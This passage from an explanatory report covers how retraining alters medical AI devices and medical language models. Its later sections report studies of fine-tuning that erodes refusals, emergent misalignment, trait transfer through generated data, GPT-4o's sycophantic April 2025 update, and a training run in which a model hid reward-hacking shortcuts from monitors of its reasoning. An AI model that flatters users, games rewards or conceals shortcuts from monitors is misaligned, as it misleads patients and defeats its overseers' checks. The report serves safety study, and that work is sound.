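*Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) searched the FDA's authorisation documents for updates to AI devices. The search covered the 521 authorisations on the agency's list as of October 2022, plus 46 from the following nine months that named a listed device as their predecessor. The study counted an authorisation as an update if the manufacturer had compared the new device with its own earlier AI product in the same regulatory category. On this basis, the 567 authorisations covered 416 separate devices.

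Manufacturers had updated 101 of the 416 devices at least once, but they reported retraining on new data for only six. The most common change, in 55 devices, was a new prediction task, such as extending a wrist-fracture detector to ankles and elbows. Another 21 devices accepted a new kind of input, 13 had a new model design, five covered a new patient group, and 37 had changes only to the surrounding software or hardware. Some devices had several kinds of change. For 22 devices (21 in the paper's limitations section), the manufacturer reported unspecified changes such as "additional algorithmic enhancements". Some of these may have involved retraining, so the true number of retrained devices could be higher than six.

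Even the six disclosures included little detail. Three included some indication of scale: 400 scans for a prostate MRI product, twice as much data for a mammography product, and 30% more for a heart ultrasound product. The other three mentioned only a larger dataset or additional data. A hospital could not have told from such descriptions whether the new patients resembled its own.

Updates of any kind came a median of 17 months after the previous authorisation. Wu and colleagues estimated that 20% of devices receive some update within two years, but that only 1.4% have a reported retraining in that time. These figures leave out any retraining that did not lead to a new authorisation, and the market has since grown a great deal. The later surveys by Lunde and by Ren and colleagues covered patient outcomes and recalls, not retraining. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*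 (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 2024 count as evidence that few devices report retraining.

### Wrong or shifted labels

A model learns whatever its labels record, so a new labelling method can change the model even if the patients stay the same. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest films from three American hospital systems, each with its own labelling method. In Indiana, curators read the radiology reports themselves. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) used software with handwritten language rules. For Mount Sinai in New York, the researchers trained their own software on 405 reports they had labelled by hand.

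By these labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Much of the gap is probably real, because the Mount Sinai patients were older and many were on hospital wards. But some of it could come from differences in labelling, and the figures don't show how much. A developer who retrained an NIH model on Mount Sinai films might therefore change the criteria for labelling a film as pneumonia, as well as how common pneumonia is in the training data.

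Some labelling changes do no harm. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* describes models that identify the cause of a respiratory infection, trained on data in which some patients had not had every test. Treating missing results as negative gave an average AUC of 0.7653, and filling them in at random, in proportion to how common each infection was, gave 0.7605. A small difference is to be expected, because only 2,161 of the 24,689 samples had missing results. As with tampering, labelling errors are more dangerous when they are concentrated in one kind of patient than when they are scattered.

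A labelling fault may show up as a jump in the share of positive examples between the old training set and the new one, or as a loss of sensitivity in one group. A faulty script makes the same error on every report that meets its conditions, so running the old script on the same reports should restore the old labels and account for every difference. Edits by hand would leave differences that neither script would produce. This check is useful when the affected films all come from one hospital, which could easily lead an investigator to suspect an insider. It cannot rule out that someone altered the script on purpose, so the investigator would also need the record of who changed the code.

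### Answers that leak into the inputs

Leakage occurs when a model trains on information that will not yet exist when it makes its prediction. This is an easy mistake because developers train on completed records, which include what happened to the patient after that point.

In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced label leakage to see how large its effect could be. They used 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital to train models to predict death in hospital from diagnostic billing codes alone. The best model reached an AUC of 0.976, higher than published models that used much more information from the same hospital's records. But the hospital finalises its codes only after discharge, and the most predictive ones included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. One model also relied on the code for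 a superficial injury to the cornea, possibly because clinicians record minor problems only when a patient is fairly stable.

Many researchers have made this mistake. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies that used this database or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted an event during the current admission, 37 (40%) used that admission's codes as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against it. These were research models, so the 40% rate may not apply to commercial devices.

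A retrained version that has picked up a leaked input will score much higher than its predecessor in testing but perform worse than expected on the ward, where the input is still blank. A model with a backdoor can also pass every test and fail on real patients, but it fails only when the trigger is present, whereas leakage affects nearly every current patient because their records are incomplete. Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to select data by when the record system stored it. Repeating the test with only the entries stored before each prediction would expose the fault, because the inflated score would fall sharply.

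### Shortcuts that identify the hospital

A shortcut is a feature, like the chest drains described earlier, that predicts the label without being a sign of the disease. Pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH that Zech and colleagues could get an AUC of 0.861 on the combined films by ranking them by hospital alone. A model can easily learn to do the same. The team trained a model to recognise the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the films from each hospital.

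The pneumonia model trained on films from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test set. It scored only 0.805 and 0.733 on each hospital's films separately, so a large part of its success on the combined set came from telling the hospitals apart. On films from Indiana, which had supplied none of its training data, it scored 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for models trained at a single hospital. However, Indiana had just 39 films with pneumonia, and the margins of error overlap. Combining the data did not harm the model's performance, but it made the combined test score a poor guide to how the model would perform elsewhere.

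To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model scored higher on its own test set, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. Choosing hospitals that are close together may not solve the problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals, and that models trained on X-rays from a single region also did badly elsewhere.

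A shortcut and a backdoor trigger can look identical to a tester. Zech and colleagues' model recognised NIH films partly by the small marker that shows the left or right side of the body. If covering such a marker changes a pneumonia score, the tester knows that the marker affects the output, but not whether anyone put it there on purpose. The training films help to settle this, because an attacker's trigger would usually appear on wrongly labelled films, whereas a hospital's ordinary markings appear on all its films, most of them correctly labelled.

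### Different image processing in training and in use

Other software prepares each X-ray before the model receives it. Zech and colleagues shrank every film to 224 by 224 pixels and removed side views with a separate model, which sorted 187 of 190 Mount Sinai test films correctly. A product has to repeat this preparation exactly. If engineers crop or scale images differently when they retrain the model, but the hospital's software keeps the old method, the new model will receive images unlike the ones it was trained on.

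The effect can go in either direction, as it did in the ultrasound study described earlier. In that study the images changed and the weights did not, but combining new weights with old image processing would create the same kind of mismatch. The size of the mismatch would depend on the processing step.

Inconsistent processing within the training set causes a different fault. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* warns that if developers prepare the images of one diagnosis differently from those of another, the model may learn to recognise the preparation instead of the disease. The study's COVID-19 models still used signs of where an image came from even after the researchers cropped the X-rays to the lungs.

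Models that read patient records have the same kind of problem when a hospital replaces its record system and someone connects a field to the wrong model input. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* recommends reviewing these connections before the new system goes live and monitoring the model's inputs and outputs afterwards. It also recommends that front-line clinicians report any model that seems to behave differently for some group of patients after the switch.

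A processing mismatch typically appears on the day of a release and affects every image that passes through the altered step, while the manufacturer's tests still look normal. Staff might reasonably suspect that someone has replaced the weights. They can check this quickly by comparing the weight file's hash with that of the approved version. If the hashes match, an engineer can run one image through both the training software and the hospital software and compare the results pixel by pixel.

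### Forgetting earlier patients

When a developer fine-tunes a model on patients from a new hospital, the model can lose what it learned at the old one unless the training data includes old examples. Wu and colleagues measured this loss in models that detect collapsed lung, using public datasets from Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and the NIH. They trained a model on each site's data, fine-tuned it on 5,000 X-rays from one of the other sites, and tested it on data from both.

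| First site | New site | AUC at first site: before / after | AUC at new site: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Beth Israel | 0.853 / 0.688 | 0.830 / 0.867 |
| Stanford | NIH | 0.853 / 0.632 | 0.823 / 0.835 |
| Beth Israel | Stanford | 0.878 / 0.717 | 0.799 / 0.821 |
| Beth Israel | NIH | 0.878 / 0.610 | 0.782 / 0.850 |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.835 / 0.739 | 0.727 / 0.809 |
| NIH | Beth Israel | 0.835 / 0.691 | 0.645 / 0.883 |

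Retraining raised every model's AUC at the new site, by 0.075 on average, but lowered it at the first site, by 0.176 on average. The Stanford model gained almost nothing from retraining on NIH films and lost 0.221 at Stanford, where it would now rank about 63 of every 100 random pairs correctly instead of 85.

Wu and colleagues conclude that regulators should consider allowing a separate version for each site. Their results only partly support this conclusion, because they used one simple method, adjusting all the weights on new films for a fixed number of steps. They acknowledge that other choices, such as mixing the training data or freezing some of the weights, could change the outcome.

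Evidence from Bilionis and colleagues suggests that keeping old data helps. They retrained a model that predicts weeks of severe high blood sugar in young people with type 1 diabetes. Retraining on all earlier patients gave an average AUC of 0.64 to 0.65, compared with 0.60 to 0.61 when they used only the newest group, which was about the same as never retraining.

A manufacturer that tests the new version only on the new hospital's patients will see an improvement and release it. The first hospital will then find that its model is suddenly much worse while everyone else's seems fine, which is what a targeted attack on that hospital would look like. If the manufacturer kept the old weights and the fine-tuning data, it can repeat the fine-tuning to find the cause, since a loss caused by forgetting will reappear each time and one caused by someone editing the finished file will not.

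### Chance differences between training runs

Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the examples. A number called the random seed determines these choices, so two runs with the same data and code but different seeds produce different models. For each setting in their study, Wu and colleagues trained five models that differed only in the seed, and the AUC varied by up to 0.056 between them. Three of the six improvements in the table are smaller than that, although the table is more reliable than this comparison suggests because its figures are calculated from the averaged predictions of all five models. A manufacturer that compares one run of the old model with one run of the new could easily mistake random variation for an improvement.

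Two models can also have the same AUC and disagree about individual patients. Bilionis and colleagues divided four datasets, with about 11,300 weeks of glucose readings from 496 participants, into six periods each and retrained their models as each new period's data arrived. Between one version and the next, up to 7% of the weekly predictions switched between high and low risk. Unstable predictions affected 5.4% of patients from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. Two models from the same stage that performed almost equally well typically disagreed on 20% to 32% of predictions. However, these models had a low AUC (0.65). When the data contain little information about who is at risk, many different models fit them about equally well, so disagreement on this scale is less likely with a strong X-ray classifier.

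Random variation usually shows up as new errors with no obvious pattern. A clinician who remembers a case that the old version caught and the new one missed may suspect that somebody has interfered with the model. Retraining with several new random seeds can help identify the cause. An error that appears in only some runs is probably due to chance, while one that appears in every run probably comes from something the runs share, such as the data or the code.

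### When a model's warnings change its next training set

A model that predicts future events can also distort the data used to retrain it, because clinicians may act on its predictions and prevent those events. Suppose 100 patients arrive on a ward with the same worrying pattern of blood results, and 60 of them would deteriorate under ordinary care.

1. The model gives these patients a 60% risk and warns the staff.
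2. The staff treat them early and prevent 20 of the 60 deteriorations.
3. The hospital's records now show 100 patients with this pattern, of whom 40 deteriorated.
4. The manufacturer retrains the model on these records, and the new version learns that the pattern carries a 40% risk.
5. If the threshold for a warning is 50%, the new version stays silent. The next 100 patients receive ordinary care, and 60 deteriorate.

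Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this loop with intensive care records in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, a preprint that preceded their 2023 article in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They divided the records into ten periods and trained a model on the first period to predict death. In each later period, they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival for a fixed share of the patients the model had correctly flagged, as if the warning had saved them. They then retrained the model and reset its threshold to keep sensitivity at 90%.

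With a share of 5%, the AUC after one retraining was 0.74, compared with 0.82 when the model had no effect on patients. Specificity was 0.27 instead of 0.44, which means 730 false alarms for every 1,000 survivors instead of 560. Raising the share to 50% made little further difference. Average specificity over all the retrainings was 0.60 with no effect on patients, 0.48 at 5% and 0.41 at 50%. Prevented deaths may not account for the whole decline, because the simulation also assumed that 1% of patients correctly rated as low risk died after staff paid them less attention.

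A study of a working system suggests a smaller effect. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch, which warns of deterioration on medical wards, since 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) used surveys and chart reviews of 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevents the outcome. The simulation closest to the real system used a rate of 10%, twice Vaid and colleagues' lowest. The AUC still changed by less than 2% at each retraining, although the losses added up over time. The two studies used different patients and models, and Colacci and colleagues have presented theirs only as a brief poster. But they based their assumptions on what clinicians did, so the dramatic fall that Vaid and colleagues reported at 5% should not be treated as a forecast for every hospital.

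The loop can also run the other way, when staff act on a false alarm and make it come true. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that wrongly predicts that an intensive care patient will die. The staff believe it and switch to palliative care, the patient dies, and the prediction is recorded as correct. In simulations based on 31,269 intensive care stays, with staff who always followed the model, a simple model that began with a false alarm rate of 20% produced more false alarms with each update, while its AUC barely changed. The increase was slower when staff sometimes overruled the model. The paper calls this a worst-case analysis, and real clinicians would not withdraw treatment because of a score alone.

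*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the same team, examined what makes this second loop worse. Large neural networks deteriorated faster than simple models when the false alarm rate was high, because they could fit the corrupted labels more closely. Frequent updates did little extra harm if developers kept all the old data, but considerable harm if they discarded it. Standard methods for finding mislabelled examples worked less well on errors the model had caused than on random ones, and on one non-medical dataset they did no better than chance.

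The most effective remedy in the intensive care simulations was to train the new model without any of the patients the old model had flagged. Colacci and colleagues also found that removing flagged patients who did not deteriorate may help. Vaid and colleagues, however, found that neither removing patients nor adding an input that recorded whether staff had acted on a warning fully restored specificity. Removing patients also leaves fewer severely ill patients to learn from.

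Preventing outcomes does not alter the retraining data of a model that only diagnoses a condition already present, such as the triage model for collapsed lungs, because treatment cannot change what the X-ray showed. But one model's success can affect another model's training data. Vaid and colleagues simulated a warning system for kidney injury that prevented 5% of the events it correctly predicted, which removed 18 of the 404 deaths linked to kidney injury from the records. A new model for predicting death, trained on those records, had a specificity of 0.58 instead of 0.63.

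These loops are hard to see in routine monitoring. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* points out that a model can stay accurate after release while harming patients, and that a decline in its ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may mean it is helping them. A silent trial, in which the model runs but clinicians do not see its output, cannot reveal a loop either, because nobody acts on the predictions.

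An investigator who suspected tampering would find training records of patients who looked gravely ill but were labelled as having good outcomes. A saboteur would create such records to make a model miss the sickest patients. Checking the labels against the patients' charts would show that they are all correct, which makes false labelling unlikely but could also lead the investigator to declare the data sound and approve another round of retraining. To find the feedback loop, the hospital needs a log of which patients triggered a warning and what staff did in response. Vaid and colleagues urge hospitals to start keeping one immediately.

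## Accidental changes in the behaviour of medical language models

Retraining a language model can change how it behaves in situations its developer never considered, because the same weights produce every kind of answer. For example, the weights of a model that drafts discharge summaries also determine how it would reply to someone who asked how many tablets make a fatal overdose. If the manufacturer fine-tunes the model on well-written summaries, the loss function measures only how closely its text matches those summaries. The reply about the overdose can change a great deal without affecting the loss, and a test of summary quality won't reveal the change.

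Such a change does no harm if the product only receives consultation notes, but it matters when patients or clinicians can type whatever they like, as with a symptom checker or a tool that answers clinical questions.

### Weaker refusals after fine-tuning

Suppliers usually wait until late in a foundation model's training to teach it to decline dangerous requests. They first show it example answers and then use reinforcement learning, which means training on ratings of the model's own answers. A customer may then fine-tune the model on its own data. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing safety after fine-tuning, points out that nobody repeats the expensive reinforcement learning at this stage, so the supplier assumes the model will still decline dangerous requests afterwards.

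*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) provided early evidence against that assumption. In its experiments, fine-tuning on no more than 100 openly harmful examples removed most of the refusals from two models, although the developers had used thousands or millions of examples to teach the models to refuse. The removal was deliberate, but the paper also warned that customers could weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune on ordinary instructions.

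*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) suggests that harmless examples may make a model more compliant in general if they teach it to answer questions it used to refuse. A medical dataset could plausibly do this, since clinicians need frank answers about lethal doses and drug abuse that a cautious general model might withhold. In tests on three models, a dataset without harmful content weakened refusals substantially, but only under fairly specific conditions that the researchers had designed the data to meet. Most harmless datasets would probably do less damage.

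In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) compiled 1,100 risky requests to test how medical models behave, on subjects such as covert poisoning, overdose and drug interactions. GPT-5 judged whether each answer was unsafe and whether it included harmful detail that someone could act on. The table compares two general chat models with medical models from the same families.

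| Model | Type | Unsafe answers | Answers with actionable harmful detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | Medical | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | Medical | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | Medical | 61.2% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B | Medical | 22.6% | 19.1% |

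Li and colleagues present UltraMedical as their clearest example of fine-tuning making a model less safe. But the comparison shows a loss of refusals only if UltraMedical's developers started from the Instruct version. If they started from Meta's base model, which has not had the same safety training, the model had few refusals to lose. The model with "Instruct-Medical-Finetuned" in its name is probably a fairer comparison, and its unsafe answers rose from about 18 to 53 in 1,100. For the Qwen pair, the difference is about 21 answers, which could be due to chance.

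*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about UltraMedical, finding it consistently safer than its general counterpart, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. Overall, medical fine-tuning brought no significant safety benefit. The two studies set different tasks, controlling a robot in one and answering questions, such as one about poisons, in the other. They may also have compared the medical models with different general models. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on a published safety score for a medical model unless the test resembles the product's use.

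Many of the requests in Li and colleagues' test would come from someone planning to hurt another person. The results are therefore more relevant to a public chatbot than to software that only hospital staff can use, where refusing to discuss a toxic dose could harm a patient.

A supplier's new release can also change these rates. In the same test, GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of requests (about 2 answers) and the later GPT-5.5 to 4.1% (about 45). Newer models have since replaced both, but a manufacturer that moved its product from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5 would have taken on this increase in unsafe answers without doing any fine-tuning.

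### Bad advice on one subject and misconduct on others

Narrow training can also produce behaviour with no obvious connection to the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming, an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment.

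In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then tested whether bad advice would do the same. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. An obviously wrong health answer might tell people never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked each copy 44 new questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

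Every set of wrong answers produced misaligned models, and no set of correct answers did. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to spot when skimming the data, did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones. About 10 of the 44 questions were about health, so faults in a dataset on another subject could in principle affect medical answers.

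The team proposes that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pre-training text, including cruel and sarcastic ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens one of these characters because doing so makes bad advice more likely. The character's other habits then become stronger too. To look for evidence, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features, some of which people can interpret. One feature, which normally responded to the speech of morally questionable characters, was more active in all the misaligned models. When the team increased its activity in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers, and reducing it in the misaligned models made them behave better. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but nine other features also affected the behaviour, and the full mechanism is probably more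 complicated.

Models can become misaligned without seeing any bad text. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model received only a score for each answer, and it became misaligned in many of the subjects they tried. The researchers did this on purpose, but a manufacturer could do something similar by accident if a fault in its scoring software consistently favoured wrong answers.

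Studies disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The two teams probably trained for different lengths of time and counted different things as misaligned. What they count matters because two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in entirely different ways, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out after testing eight models on thirteen datasets. In a medical product, harmful advice to patients is much more worrying than statements about wanting to rule the world. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on bad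 advice were more likely to give harmful advice, while those trained on insecure code more often mentioned control or violated privacy.

### Data that is wrong by mistake

All of these experiments used deliberately bad answers, most of them written by a language model that was told to write them. An honest mistake that produced the same text would have the same effect. However, honest mistakes tend to produce different text, and several findings suggest that their effect would usually be weaker.

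Most datasets compiled in good faith are largely correct. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health answers in a set of fixed size, and mild misalignment appeared when a quarter were wrong, or about 1,500 of 6,000. Scattered clinical errors would seldom reach that share. A pipeline fault could, for example by pairing a quarter of the questions with answers from the wrong rows, but those answers would be irrelevant rather than subtly misleading. However, a feature inside the model linked to cruel characters became more active when only 5% of the answers were wrong, while the misalignment score on the team's behavioural test was still zero. The feature might therefore be a useful early warning, but nobody has shown that a 5% error rate harms users.

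The way errors are worded also seems to matter. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) examined 6,849 examples of medical advice to find which words caused emergent misalignment. In a Llama model, the influential words were more often expressions of unwarranted certainty than medical terms. Excluding the most influential words from the training loss reduced misalignment by a factor of 23 in Llama and 36 in Qwen, whereas excluding the same number of random words made no difference. If this holds more widely, a wrong dose in a cautiously worded clinical letter may be less likely to change a model's general conduct than confident bad advice to a patient, although the model would still learn the wrong dose.

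*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that presenting the same content in another format reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. Most of the medical experiments used a question-and-answer format, which resembles a patient chatbot's training data more than a scribe's or a summariser's.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on text that people had written for other purposes. These models became broadly misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent or if the original model already had a mild problem. In one case, an internal version of GPT-4o without the usual safety training sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users who had not mentioned it, and fine-tuning on harmless human-written data made this more frequent. Harmless data can therefore amplify a fault already in the model, so a medical manufacturer would have good reason to test for such faults before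 fine-tuning.

Other language models graded most of the answers in this research. Wang and colleagues read a sample of the answers their grader had marked as misaligned and confirmed that most were. That check would catch false alarms but not bad answers the grader had passed. Li and colleagues had human experts review a subset of GPT-5's judgements. None of these studies followed a clinical product in use, so they give no basis for estimating how many patients, if any, have received worse advice because of emergent misalignment.

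### Traits passed on through generated data

Real patient records are private and scarce, so developers may have one model write training examples for another. A person can check those examples for errors, but a trait of the first model can sometimes pass to the second through text that contains no sign of it.

Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025. They told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another model, the student, on those numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the student sometimes picked up the obsession and answered questions with lines like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in small Qwen and Gemma models.

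The researchers deliberately chose the trait, a fondness for cats, but the numbers were not bad data in any ordinary sense, and no reviewer could have found the trait by reading them. A medical manufacturer might have the same difficulty if it used a model with an unnoticed bias, such as playing down pain, to write thousands of sample consultations. This is speculation, because a fondness for cats is very different from a clinical bias and these experiments did not involve medical products. A sample consultation could also pass on such a bias openly, in the doctor's words, which is a simpler explanation to check first.

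*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small added component. If so, the problem would be more limited, but medical companies would still face it, because *SafeTuneBed* describes LoRA and similar methods as the typical way for customers to fine-tune a supplier's model. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether the explanation holds for the GPT models.

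### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented accidental change in a widely used language model affected ChatGPT, a general chatbot that many people consult about their health. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o made the model too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

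The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward to the reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward probably favoured agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping the tendency to agree in check. OpenAI made this early assessment a week after the release and did not report an experiment that separated the effect of each change.

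OpenAI had tested the update in several ways:

- Its standard automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally gave good results.
- A small group of users tried the new version in a trial against the old one, and they seemed to like it.
- Safety tests covered questions about suicide and health, but the tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though nobody had asked them to look for excessive agreement.

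No test specifically measured agreement. The user trial may have hidden the problem, since it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had helped cause it. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed ChatGPT's prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

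OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that it would treat this use with greater care. In its account, OpenAI did not report any injuries or estimate how many conversations about health were affected.

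Excessive agreement can also produce false medical statements. *When helpfulness backfires* found that language models often complied with illogical requests for medical information even when they had the knowledge to recognise the error. A patient who asks a question based on a false belief may therefore get an answer that supports it. The study did not test the April update, but it shows why a clinical product that learns from its users' ratings should also be tested on requests where the correct response is to disagree.

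### Google's penalty on written reasoning

An accidental penalty at Google shows how training can hide a behaviour instead of removing it. The case is not medical, and the model was never released. Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes a particular test but doesn't solve the problem.

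Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, states that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose by about as much as the signs of them, unmentioned shortcuts became roughly four times as common.

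Google compared this with a similar run in which the scoring system no longer had access to the reasoning. The model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline. But this was one small run, separate from the training of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ in other systems.

OpenAI made a similar mistake, with less obvious consequences, when it accidentally gave scoring systems access to some models' written reasoning during reinforcement learning. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss in how well people could monitor those models. The company could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects enough pressure of this kind to make the reasoning less informative.

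A medical manufacturer that uses a model's written reasoning as a safety check could make that check unreliable by training the model on how its reasoning looks. For example, if clinicians dislike seeing that a model has guessed a missing blood result, the manufacturer might penalise any reasoning that mentions a guess. The model might then guess less, or it might guess just as often without saying so. The manufacturer could find out which by removing blood results from test cases and checking the final answers rather than the reasoning.

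### Preventing and repairing the damage with further training

Developers often include examples of safe behaviour in the fine-tuning data to keep a model from losing its refusals. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that this reduces the loss of safety, and analyses another method that keeps the new weights close to the old ones. Medical products may need their own examples. In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025), four general models all complied with a sample request that the researchers considered dangerous in health care, so preserving the original refusals would not have been enough. After further training, the models still differed in how they refused. Developers can also add a separate filter to block unsafe answers. Li and colleagues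 found that such filters reduced some failures but often blocked clumsily and gave the user little safe help.

Ordinary conversation in the training data may also prevent emergent misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six models on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, with ordinary chat making up half of each dataset. Five, including both medical models, showed negligible misalignment, and the sixth gave misaligned answers 18% of the time. This protection isn't dependable, since Epifano's medical experiment, described below, also mixed in ordinary chat and still produced a misaligned model.

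Stopping training earlier can also help. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so in most cases stopping earlier avoided the misalignment and kept more than 90% of the task performance. Where a customer could not inspect intermediate versions, a lower learning rate, meaning smaller adjustments to the weights at each step, removed 76.5% of the misalignment. A manufacturer can follow this advice only if it measures general behaviour during training as well as task performance.

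In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice and ordinary chat, then repeated the training with a quarter of the bad answers either deleted or corrected. Correcting them reduced misalignment by about a third and improved the model's answers to new medical questions, while deleting them had little measurable effect. Correction takes more work because someone with medical knowledge has to write or check each new answer. Epifano tested only one model and left three-quarters of the bad answers in place, so deletion might still work in a dataset with only a few errors.

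A little further training can correct much of the misalignment in a finished model. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of training on correct health advice left 0.5% misaligned. On a broader set of tests, however, some kinds of misconduct remained above their original levels after 180 steps.

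Later work suggests that such a repair may achieve less than it appears to. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly made models misaligned and then retrained them on good data. The rapid recovery largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences in answer length, which suggests that some apparent repairs reflect a change of style. Repair may still be possible, but a manufacturer would need to check that its good and bad examples have similar lengths before trusting a quick improvement.

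The choice of repair data also affects how well the repair works. Epifano found that a short round of training on corrected medical answers worked better than the same amount of ordinary chat, and that the corrections did not have to answer the same questions as the bad advice. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model repaired with health advice had almost recovered its general behaviour but still wrote insecure code more often than the model repaired with secure code. Similarly, a medical model repaired with unrelated data might stop giving malicious answers but still recommend the wrong drug, so the manufacturer would have to test for the original medical fault separately.

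## Recording what went into each version

Many of the checks described so far depend on records made before anything went wrong. An engineer can rerun an old labelling script, repeat a fine-tuning run or recognise an altered weights file only if the manufacturer kept the script, the data and the original file's hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and changing even one weight gives a completely different hash.

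### Contents of a version record

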